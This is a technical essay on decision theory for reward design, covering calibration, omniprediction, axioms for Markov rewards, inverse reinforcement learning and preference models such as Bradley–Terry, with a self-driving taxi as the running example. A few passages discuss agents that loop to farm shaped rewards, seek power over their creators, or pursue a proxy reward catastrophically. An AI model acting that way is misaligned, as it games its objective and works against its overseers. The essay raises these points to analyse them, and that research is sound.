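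Users whose loss is in the family are guaranteed that they can't do better by acting on the forecasts as if they had one of the other losses, and that they will know their average loss in advance. Knowing it in advance helps a hospital that may never find out how its patients fared. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. In tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recalibrating neural networks this way led to better decisions than existing methods.

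Both guarantees hold on average over the population, and neither ensures that the forecasts are informative. For example, forecasting the overall rate for everyone is also decision calibrated. A taxi company with these forecasts could accurately predict the total cost of its crashes, but it could do little to prevent them.

### U-calibration and forecasting online

Some forecasters have to predict events one after another without assuming that the future resembles the past. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures the regret of each user who acts on such forecasts, which is the user's total loss minus the total loss from acting every time on the event's overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with a bounded loss function could have. If this error grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, every user's average regret shrinks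 towards zero.

A good score on one loss doesn't ensure this, as forecasters A and B showed. Forecasts can fall short even when they score better on that loss than always forecasting the overall frequency. In an example from the paper, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 is right on 80% of rounds. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 from always saying one half. But a user might gain 0.9 for a correct bet on the event and lose 0.1 for a wrong one, and gain 0.1 for a correct bet against it and lose 0.9 for a wrong one. This user averages 0.3 per round by following the forecasts and 0.4 by always betting on the event. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has this weakness for some other loss.

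Calibration protects every user, since no user's regret exceeds four times the calibration error. But in the worst case the calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528, while an algorithm in the paper keeps the expected U-calibration error to about √T. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo and Senapati, 2024) shows that the best achievable rate with K possible outcomes is √(KT).

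A taxi with a camera should do better than the overall frequency. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, compare the forecaster with a finite set of predictors that also see the current scene. Their bounds, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the losses and predictors, are:

| Losses to serve at once | Growth of regret |
| --- | --- |
| A finite list of mixable proper losses | constant |
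| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) |
| A finite list of bounded losses | √T |
| All losses with a limited slope | √T |
| All bounded proper losses | T |

A loss is mixable if, roughly, one forecast can always replace a weighted mixture of forecasts, whichever outcome occurs. The Brier and logarithmic scores are mixable, but the taxi's braking loss isn't, because it jumps at a threshold. A single algorithm achieves the first four rates, and the T^(1/3) rate is the best possible.

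The last row means that no forecaster can make average regret shrink for all bounded proper losses, even against two straight-line predictors. In the proof, the outcomes are coin flips, and the scenes depend on earlier outcomes so that afterwards there is always some threshold at which one of the predictors was never wrong. The forecaster couldn't have known that threshold in advance. A company can avoid the problem by listing the thresholds it might use, since regret then grows like √T and increases only with the logarithm of the list's length. The impossibility also relies on an adversary choosing the scenes. From a random sample of crossings, the company can learn an omnipredictor for all bounded proper losses, provided its comparison models are simple enough.

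### What the company still has to choose

These results let a company train without committing to one loss, but it still needs to justify the family of losses. An omnipredictor's forecasts can be badly wrong without any loss in the family penalizing the error. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that their average needn't even match the event's overall frequency. In the earlier example, raising the forecast of 0.04 to 0.9 changes nothing for the taxi or the robot, which brake for those pedestrians anyway. But the average forecast rises to about 23%, when only 1.5% of pedestrians step out. If the company later adds a vehicle for which a miss has a loss of only 10, that vehicle should brake above 9%. With the inflated forecast, it would brake for all 1,000 of those pedestrians, making 960 needless stops to avoid 40 misses with a total loss of 400.

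The predictor also has to predict the outcome that the loss depends on. A predictor of whether a pedestrian steps out can't serve a loss that depends on how far they walk. When the outcome is a number, such as minutes of delay, a predicted mean doesn't determine the median or the 90% quantile. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (2024) shows that about 1/ε^(2/3) numbers per prediction are enough to approximate every convex loss of limited slope to within ε. For an error of 0.01, that is around 20 numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms, rather than a distribution over 100 intervals. The comparison class matters too, as the rain example showed.

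Finally, the taxi can't act on a forecast of 0.01 until someone decides how bad a miss is. Postponing that decision is still useful, because the designer can look at real crash rates first and change the penalty without retraining the model. But the designer has to justify a penalty of 199 in the same way whether it is used in training or entered when the taxi goes into service.

### When acting changes the outcome

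These guarantees all assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption fails in the earlier example, where pedestrians step out mostly in front of braking cars. A model trained on the logs of a taxi that always braked would forecast a probability of one half that a pedestrian steps out. With a loss of 1000 for a crash, driving on would appear to have an expected loss of 500, when it is really 0.8.

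Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, address this by giving the predictor the action as well as the scene, so it forecasts one probability if the taxi brakes and another if it drives on. The taxi then picks the action with the lower expected loss. They prove that such omnipredictors exist for any family of bounded losses, and that their complexity depends on the losses and comparison models, not on how complicated the world is.

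The family can include losses that reward changing the outcome as well as losses that reward predicting it. If the company scored its taxis only on how accurately they predicted being late, a taxi could do well by always predicting it would be late and then driving slowly. Kim and Perdomo's method lets the company compare the two kinds of loss after training, but the company still has to choose between them.

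The method for learning such a predictor assumes data with randomly assigned actions. It is reasonable to randomize online advertisements, but not a taxi's actions as it approaches a real pedestrian, so the company would probably have to use a simulator, whose pedestrians may behave differently from real ones. The method also assumes that the taxi's decisions don't change which scenes it encounters. But if people learn that the taxis always brake, more of them may wait at the edge of the kerb.

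## When a goal over time can be written as rewards

When a decision at one crossing affects many later ones, the designer has to judge whole trips, or years of trips. The usual justification for using rewards for this is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. According to this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

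Bowling and colleagues made the hypothesis precise enough to prove or refute. They represent a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. The preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only determines the lottery each policy leads to. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the designer always finds its lottery over histories so far at least as good as the other's. This covers tasks that never end, where total rewards may grow without limit but a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually stays ahead. The rule can leave some pairs of policies unranked. If one policy's total reward alternates forever between 1 and 0 while another's stays at 0.5, neither stays ahead, so neither is at least as good as the other.

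### Rewards that depend on the whole history

If the designer's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u over histories represents them. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and write h·t for the history h followed by the step t, where a step is one observation and one action. The reward for taking step t after h can then be the change in utility,

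u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the full history. So the four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

The agent may be unable to compute such a reward. Suppose passengers tolerate one hard stop per trip but complain about a second, and the designer assigns a utility of 0 to a trip with one hard stop and −5 to a trip with two. The camera image and the braking can be identical at both stops, but the reward is 0 for the first and −5 for the second. In this example, the taxi only has to remember whether it has already made a hard stop. But if there are ten possibilities for each step, a trip of 60 steps has 10⁶⁰ possible histories, and the four axioms allow each to have an unrelated utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that an outside observer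 with limited memory may not be able to compute the reward either.

Most reinforcement learning therefore uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. These need a further axiom.

### The fifth axiom

Write t·A for the lottery that starts with step t and continues with a history drawn from lottery A. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that each step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

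- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

To see what this means, write down the expected utilities of the two gambles and multiply both by 1 + γ(t). Indifference requires

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

which we can rearrange as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Placing t before two histories therefore multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). For example, let t be a minute's wait at a red light, and suppose a punctual trip and a late one are equally likely. If γ(t) is 1, the designer doesn't mind whether the wait comes before the punctual trip or the late one. If γ(t) is one half, the wait makes everything after it matter half as much.

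Now let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0, and call u(t) the reward r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any history h. Applying it repeatedly gives a history of three steps the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, if u has this form, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is, and running the algebra backwards gives the axiom. Preferences therefore satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward and a discount for each step can represent them.

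The designer who minds only the second hard stop violates the fifth axiom. A hard stop and a gentle one are equally good on their own, but after an earlier hard stop they differ by 5, and multiplying a difference of 0 by γ cannot give 5.

With the fifth axiom, a taxi with ten possible steps needs only ten rewards and ten discounts. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them by asking about each step on its own and each step repeated. If one hard stop has a utility of −2 and two in a row have −3.5, then −3.5 = −2 + γ × (−2), so γ is 0.75. (When a step's reward is zero, the designer has to follow it with some other step instead.)

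The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Adding a constant to every reward, unlike adding one to a utility function, can change the preferences, because a longer history includes the constant more times. Suppose the taxi receives −1 for arriving late and there is no discounting. If an engineer adds 0.01 to the reward for every second, a trip that takes 200 seconds longer gains 2 and loses only 1 for lateness, so the slower trip has the higher total reward.

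### What discounting assumes

As Bowling and colleagues report, Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount, which is the same at every step, can't capture every preference we might consider rational. For a taxi company, waiting at a red light may leave the importance of later events unchanged, while dropping off the last passenger may halve it and the end of a trip may reduce it to zero. A fixed discount would be the same in all three cases. Pitis justified a variable discount by adding several conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and applying them to preferences over state-policy pairs instead of histories.

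Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) need only one extra axiom for a similar result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Their axiom says that how the agent reached a state never affects the ranking of the futures that start there. This is the original version of the memorylessness condition described earlier, without the exception for events that end the task.

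The proof uses the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under memorylessness, the designer ranks possible futures in the same way whether or not step t comes first. So u(t·L) and u(L), as functions of the future L, are both expected utilities for the same preferences. One must therefore be a positive affine transformation of the other:

u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), with m(t) > 0.

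This is the same form as before, except that the multiplier m(t) can be greater than 1. For instance, picking up a child might double the importance of everything that happens afterwards. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is essentially their axiom without the upper limit on γ. A designer who accepts memorylessness therefore still has to decide whether an event can make what follows more important.

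Memorylessness also rules out some familiar attitudes to delay. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Under memorylessness, putting the same 100-day wait before both options multiplies their utilities by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each, so it can't reverse their order.

A stronger axiom, additivity, removes discounting altogether. It applies to gambles in which one branch starts with the same events whichever option the designer picks. Under additivity, changing those events can't change the preference, even if the other branches differ. To see the effect, start with an even chance of either the future τ or nothing. We can write this gamble with τ in the first branch or with τ in the second, and the designer is indifferent because it is the same gamble. Now put step t at the start of the first branch in both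 versions. By additivity the designer is still indifferent, so

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] = ½r(t) + ½u(τ).

Unless τ is worth exactly as much as nothing, m(t) must be 1.

A designer who accepts additivity can still use a discount to represent the chance that the task ends. Discounting rewards by a factor of 0.99 per second gives the same expected total as leaving them undiscounted and giving a taxi trip a 1% chance of ending each second. Converting a discount into a chance of ending is a useful check, because few designers would say that a taxi trip has that chance of ending with no further reward or penalty.

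Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, suits goals for which only the final result matters. It makes the utility of a path equal to φ(end) − φ(start), for some function φ of the state. They suggest that the axiom fits chess but not figure skating. It also doesn't fit a taxi whose designer cares about hard stops.

### Two tasks that Markov rewards can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in several ways, including as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if, from the starting state, all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower value. They prove that in some environments, some tasks of this kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function.

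In the first example, the taxi starts in the garage. The only acceptable policy is to stay there and to pull over if the taxi is ever on the road. A taxi that stays in the garage never reaches the road, so the policy "stay, but speed if on the road" produces the same history and earns the same total under any reward function. Rewarding every action that matches the acceptable policy makes that policy optimal, but the other policy ties with it.

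Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their assumption that a policy's value depends only on the histories it leads to. Giving the taxi a memory doesn't help, because both policies lead to the same histories. But the designer may have a good reason to care about the unused instruction. For example, a mechanic might one day move the taxi onto the road. If the environment includes even a one in a million chance of that, a reward can distinguish the two policies.

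In the second, more troublesome kind of example, a trip has two legs, the taxi plays either news or music on each, and passengers want to hear the news exactly once. "News, then music" must beat "news, then news", which requires music to have the higher reward on the second leg. But "music, then news" must also beat "music, then music", which requires news to have the higher reward there. These can't both be true, and a discount can't help, because it multiplies the difference between the second-leg rewards by a number that is never negative.

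These preferences violate the fifth axiom, because what plays on the first leg reverses the ranking of what follows. Adding memory does work in this case, because if the state records whether the news has already played, the reward on the second leg can be 1 for news when it hasn't played and 1 for music when it has.

Requiring all acceptable policies to tie can also make a task impossible to express with rewards. If passengers want the news at least once and don't care whether they hear it twice, three of the four programmes are acceptable. For these to tie, news and music must have equal rewards on each leg, but then "music, then music" ties with them too. A reward of 1 each time the news plays puts all three acceptable programmes above the fourth, but also makes playing the news twice better than playing it once. Abel and colleagues treat ranking acceptable policies above the rest, without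 requiring them to tie, as a looser way of expressing a task.

A designer can check for such problems before training. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. The task therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities in the rewards. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that either find suitable rewards or determine that none exist. They tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found that nearly every setting had some tasks that no reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

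The check's reliability depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both. A company that designs its rewards for one city may therefore have to redesign them for another.

### Limits on expected risk

In a constrained objective, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity within a limit. Suppose the taxi should arrive on time as often as possible, but with an expected crash risk of at most 2 in a million per trip. The designer prefers any lottery within the limit to any lottery that exceeds it, and otherwise prefers the more punctual one. (The figures are invented.)

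| | Crash risk per million trips | On time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive fast | 3 | 95% |
| Drive slowly | 1 | 80% |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0% |

The designer prefers driving slowly to driving fast, because driving fast exceeds the limit on crash risk. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the taxi stays parked. The fast plan then has a crash risk of 1.5 in a million and a 47.5% chance of arriving on time, while the slow plan has a crash risk of 0.5 in a million and a 40% chance of arriving on time. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the fast plan, which violates independence.

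The designer's preferences over the same options violate continuity. The designer prefers driving slowly to staying parked, and staying parked to driving fast. Continuity requires some mixture of slow and fast driving to be exactly as good as staying parked. But a mixture that is at least half slow is within the limit and gives the taxi at least an 80% chance of arriving on time, so it is better than staying parked. Any other mixture exceeds the limit, so it is worse.

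An engineer might try to replace the limit with a penalty for risk. The most punctual plan within the limit is to toss a coin between fast and slow driving, which gives a risk of exactly 2 in a million and an 87.5% chance of being on time. With a penalty of 7.5 percentage points of punctuality for each one in a million of risk, fast driving, slow driving and the coin toss all score 72.5. With any other penalty, the coin toss scores lower than either always driving fast or always driving slowly. So no penalty makes the plan the designer wants optimal without making always driving fast optimal too. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Csaba Szepesvári that building a constraint into the reward doesn't work in general.

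Adding memory doesn't let a Markov reward express this objective, because the limit applies to a probability across all possible trips, which the record of a single trip doesn't contain. Memory can help when the limit is on something that accumulates within each trip. For example, suppose the designer assigns a fixed penalty to any trip that uses more than 10 kWh. A Markov reward can apply that penalty if the state includes a running total of energy use.

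The constrained objective is hard to defend as a description of how the designer feels about crashes, because a chance that the car stays in the garage shouldn't make fast driving acceptable. A company may still have to use such an objective if a regulator caps its fleet's crash rate.

### Penalizing variance

Another common way to make an agent cautious is to score it by the mean of its total reward minus a multiple of the variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two first rewards are equally likely and the score is the mean minus three times the variance. An agent that always chooses 1 ends with a total of 1 or 2, so its mean is 1.5, its variance is 0.25 and its score is 0.75. An agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward always ends with a total of 1, so its variance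 is 0 and its score is 1.

The second policy is the best available, but it depends on the first reward. A Markov reward always has at least one optimal policy that uses only the current state, so if the state at the time of the choice doesn't include the first reward, no Markov reward can have the same optimal policies as the goal. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal violates their fifth axiom and that adding the missing information to the state fixes this.

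Including the first reward in the state only partly solves the problem. The agent can then follow the best policy, and a Markov reward can make that policy optimal. But the goal also violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking, however much the state records. The designer prefers a certain total of 2, which scores 2, to a certain total of 1, which scores 1. Independence then requires the designer to prefer an even chance of 2 or 1 to a certain 1. But the even chance scores only 0.75, so the designer rejects it even though its total is never worse than 1 and is better half the time.

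The agent will also abandon the plan if it recalculates its score after receiving its first 1, because that reward is no longer uncertain and a certain total of 2 beats a certain total of 1. Bowling and colleagues discuss a further axiom, sequential consistency, which requires an agent to rank two continuations the same way whether the events before them are still hypothetical or have already happened.

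A designer who dislikes risk can avoid both problems by making utility rise more and more slowly with the total. If the utility of a total R is the square root of R, the value of an extra point depends on how many points the agent already has, so the state has to include the running total. Some utility functions don't even need that. Suppose the utility is 1 − 2⁻ᴿ. For a step that earns x points before a further total of R,

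1 − 2⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᴿ⁾ = (1 − 2⁻ˣ) + 2⁻ˣ(1 − 2⁻ᴿ).

This has Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's form, with a reward of 1 − 2⁻ˣ and a multiplier of 2⁻ˣ. Each point gained halves the weight on later rewards. The agent is risk-averse and doesn't need to remember its total. But if it can lose points, each point lost doubles the weight on later rewards, which requires a multiplier above 1, and the fifth axiom doesn't allow that.

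### Agents that start from a reward

The theorems so far take probabilities as given and derive rewards from preferences. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, go the other way. They take the rewards as given and ask when an agent's decisions imply beliefs. Their agent considers contracts, each of which specifies a reward, positive or negative, for every possible event. They assume that:

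- the agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both
- a contract is acceptable exactly when the reverse contract, with every sign switched, is rejectable
- any sum or positive multiple of acceptable contracts is acceptable
- a contract that can't lose is acceptable, and one that loses whatever happens is not

With finitely many events, there is then exactly one set of probabilities for which the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. For example, if an agent is indifferent to a contract that pays 1 if the pedestrian stays and −199 if the pedestrian steps out, it must give stepping out a probability of 0.5%. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to actions that affect events and to sequences of decisions, in which the probabilities depend on the agent's actions and what it has seen.

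The result assumes that the agent has an attitude to every contract, but a taxi with a single task only has to determine whether a pedestrian is above or below its braking threshold. The third assumption requires rewards to behave like utilities already. If they were amounts of money, a cautious company could reasonably accept one bet and refuse a thousand copies of it. The assumption also treats a reward of 1 as equally valuable whatever the pedestrian does, which is the convention that makes Savage's probabilities unique. Like Wald's theorem, the result holds whether or not the reward is the right one.

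AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, fits this pattern because it receives its rewards from outside. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) keeps AIXI's beliefs but replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. One motive is the concern that an agent maximizing an external reward would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. The resulting agent doesn't need the fifth axiom because its utility can depend on the whole history.

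Continuity here means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. Discounted rewards have this property. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, the rewards after the first 1,000 steps add at most about 0.004 to the total. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In an example from the paper, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one step later always earns more, but never pressing it earns nothing, so no policy is best.

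The designer also has to decide what value to give a history that stops. Some hypotheses in AIXI's beliefs predict only a finite number of steps, and researchers have often interpreted this as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. They show that if rewards are never negative and can be zero, the usual value of a reward sum equals the value computed by assuming the worst possible continuation.

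When rewards can't be zero, the choice between the two interpretations can change what an agent should do, even if its rewards and beliefs stay the same. In another of their examples, an agent can play safe at each step and earn 1, or take a risk that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If ending means earning nothing more, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, so the agent should play safe. But if the agent assumes the worst continuation after the predictions run out, and the lowest possible reward is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

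### What a reward stands for

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. On their account, rewards get their meaning from the preferences they stand for, and only once someone has chosen a rule for combining the rewards. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, just as a string of letters means nothing until it refers to something. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they stand for the same preferences, even if they share no numbers.

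This gives a way to check whether a change to a reward is harmless. Suppose an engineer helps a taxi learn by adding a reward of 1 for every 100 metres it gets closer to the airport. The taxi can then earn 2 by driving 200 metres away and coming back, and can repeat this indefinitely. If it also loses 1 for every 100 metres it moves away, the loop earns nothing. The extra rewards on any route then add up to φ(end) − φ(start), as in path-obliviousness. If every trip has the same start and end, this total is the same for every route, so the best route doesn't change. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that extra rewards must be differences of this kind, because other extra rewards can change which behaviour is best.

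Abel and Ho also suggest that the field chose its usual rule for combining rewards partly because it makes planning easy to compute. Constrained and lexicographic objectives can express more than Markov rewards, but may be harder to compute with. Ease of computation is a good reason for an engineer to prefer discounted Markov rewards, but it isn't evidence that they represent what the designer wants.

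In the taxi's case, changing the discount alone can greatly change the preferences that the rewards represent. With undiscounted rewards of −1 for arriving late and −1000 for a crash, the designer would accept up to a one in a thousand chance of a crash to avoid arriving late. With a discount of 0.99 per second, a late arrival ten minutes from now counts for about 0.0024, while a crash now still counts for 1000. The designer would then accept a crash risk of at most about 2.4 in a million.

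## Inferring the objective from people's choices

A designer who can't write down a reward for driving may still recognise good driving. The company could record skilled human drivers, or show people pairs of video clips and ask which taxi drove better, and have software fit a reward to the data. That reward would have evidence behind it, which a hand-written penalty may lack. But the software also needs a model of how people's goals lead to their choices, and the data can't supply all of it.

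### Many rewards fit the same driver

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a record of behaviour. Early algorithms by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, from 2000, assume that the person behaves optimally, but too many rewards would make the same behaviour optimal. If every step earns 0, all policies are equally good, so a reward of 0 explains any driver's behaviour. Any other constant reward does too when every trip has the same number of steps.

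Ruling out constants does not rule out the shaping terms from the previous section, which never change the best policy. With a discount factor γ, a shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that equals 0 at the end of a trip.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what several kinds of data cannot determine about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Optimal choices reveal only which actions are best in each state. If a driver brakes when a pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out, we can infer that the driver considers a crash more than 50 times as bad as being late, but not whether it is 60 times as bad or 60,000.

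A driver who makes mistakes reveals more, provided that worse mistakes are rarer in a known way. The usual assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus the best action's value and β measures the driver's reliability. The frequencies of the actions then give the sizes of these differences in value, but they don't determine shaping or how the reward is split between the possible results of one action.

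How the average reward is split between outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose driving on in a certain scene has a one in a thousand chance of a crash. Rewards of 0 for getting through and −1000 for crashing average −1. So do rewards of −2 for getting through and +998 for crashing, so we can't distinguish the two from any record of driving in that scene. In a city where the chance of a crash in the same scene is one in a hundred, driving on averages −10 under the first reward and +8 under the second. If braking earns −1, a taxi with the second reward drives on.

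| Data | What stays open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal choices in every state | any reward with the same best actions | yes |
| Choices with the assumed mistakes | shaping, and the split between results | yes |
| Comparisons of short clips with the assumed mistakes | rewards for impossible steps | yes |
| Comparisons of short clips without mistakes | the scale, and sometimes the spacing | not always |
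| Preferences between lotteries over trips | the scale, some shaping, and steps the taxi can't reach | yes |

If the company only wants the best policy for the city where it collected the data, most of these ambiguities are harmless. But comparisons made without mistakes may reveal only an order, which, as in the standard gamble, doesn't determine which risks to take. Using the learned reward in another environment is much harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data don't determine how the reward is split between results, the learned reward can make any action optimal wherever the probabilities have changed. Asking people to compare a crash with a safe arrival directly would remove the +998.

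### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumes that the company knows what kind of mistakes the driver makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including biases and errors. A driver who often passes close to pedestrians may not care about them, or may care a great deal and misjudge distances. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. In particular, three odd explanations fit every driver:

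- The driver wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The driver gets 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The driver gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows everything the driver would do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these odd explanations are among the simplest available. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A planner and a reward together determine the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each odd explanation needs only a few lines more than that. A realistic account, with separate goals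 and biases, probably needs more. Reversing the signs in a realistic account gives another of about the same length, in which the driver wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has managed to define "reasonable".

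They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planners that don't come from the observations. One example is treating a driver's apology after a near miss as evidence of a mistake. People constantly judge each other's errors and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions, and a company can reasonably rely on them. But the company has to state them and defend them separately from the driver's record, which would look the same if they were false.

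### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparing clips takes less skill than driving. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, people compare pairs of responses or clips, software fits a reward to their answers, and the system then learns to maximize that reward. The usual model of the answers is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, a person prefers A with probability

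P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The odds of choosing A are therefore exp(r(A) − r(B)) to 1. If someone picks A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. Software finds these scores by minimizing the logarithmic score of the predicted answers.

The model assumes a good deal about even one person's choices:

- Each option has a single score, which doesn't depend on the other option or on the day.
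- Odds multiply. Someone who picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time must pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.
- Equal gaps in score produce equal error rates, whether the two clips are easy or hard to compare.
- Someone who can't compare two options answers in the same way as someone who is indifferent.

The model also treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preference. Suppose a reviewer prefers arriving on time to arriving late in 75% of comparisons, and arriving late to crashing in 99.9%. The score gaps are ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and ln 999 ≈ 6.9. A taxi that maximized the expected score would accept a crash risk of up to 1.1/8.0, or about 14%, to avoid being late. For the threshold to be one in a thousand, the reviewer would have to prefer the crash only about once in 10⁴⁷⁶ comparisons. No set of answers could show that, so the company needs comparisons between risks,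 such as a late arrival against a small chance of a crash. (The fitted utilities of language models, which also come from choice frequencies, have the same weakness.)

The number of answers also matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat a reward fitted to choices as a proxy for the designer's true reward, and count how many bits of information about the true reward it contains. An answer to a two-way question supplies at most one bit, so 1,000 answers to questions fixed in advance supply at most 1,000 bits. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed reward over outcomes would need impractically many bits to be safe. Their proof assumes, among other things, that competently pursuing an arbitrary reward is far worse than acting at random. This last assumption is plausible for an agent that can reshape the world,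 but less so for a taxi that can only steer and brake.

### Return or regret

Learning an objective from people's comparisons of clips also requires choosing how to score each clip. Most researchers use the clip's partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes using regret instead, which is how far the choices in the clip fell short of the best ones available.

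Suppose a pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out in front of a taxi, and the rewards are 0 for arriving on time, −1 for arriving late and −1000 for a crash. In one clip the taxi drives on, the pedestrian stays put, and the taxi arrives on time. In the other it brakes and arrives late. The partial returns are 0 and −1, so the return model predicts that 73% of answers will favour the taxi that drove on. But driving on had an expected reward of −20, compared with −1 for braking, so its regret is 19 and the regret for braking is 0. The regret model therefore predicts that nearly everyone will favour the taxi that braked.

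To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Each move cost something, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The volunteers then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers not used to fit the models, the average logarithmic score (lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

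So the regret model did better, but 0.57 is roughly what a model would score by giving each actual answer a probability of 57%. Much of what people did fits neither model. The regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often with between about 18 and 90 answers, but with 180 or more, both models always did. The comparison favored the return model, because the researchers had collected some of the answers only to improve that model's results, and without those answers its policy was worse than moving at random.

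One reason is that when two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, so partial return predicts the same answers. Yet the constant can change which moves are best. In a game that ends at the destination, changing −1 per move to +1 gives the van a reason never to arrive. Regret depends on which moves are best, so the answers it predicts do change. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine the best policies. The regret model's weakness is that people have to know what the best move was, and a reviewer may not be able to tell, for example, whether braking was necessary.

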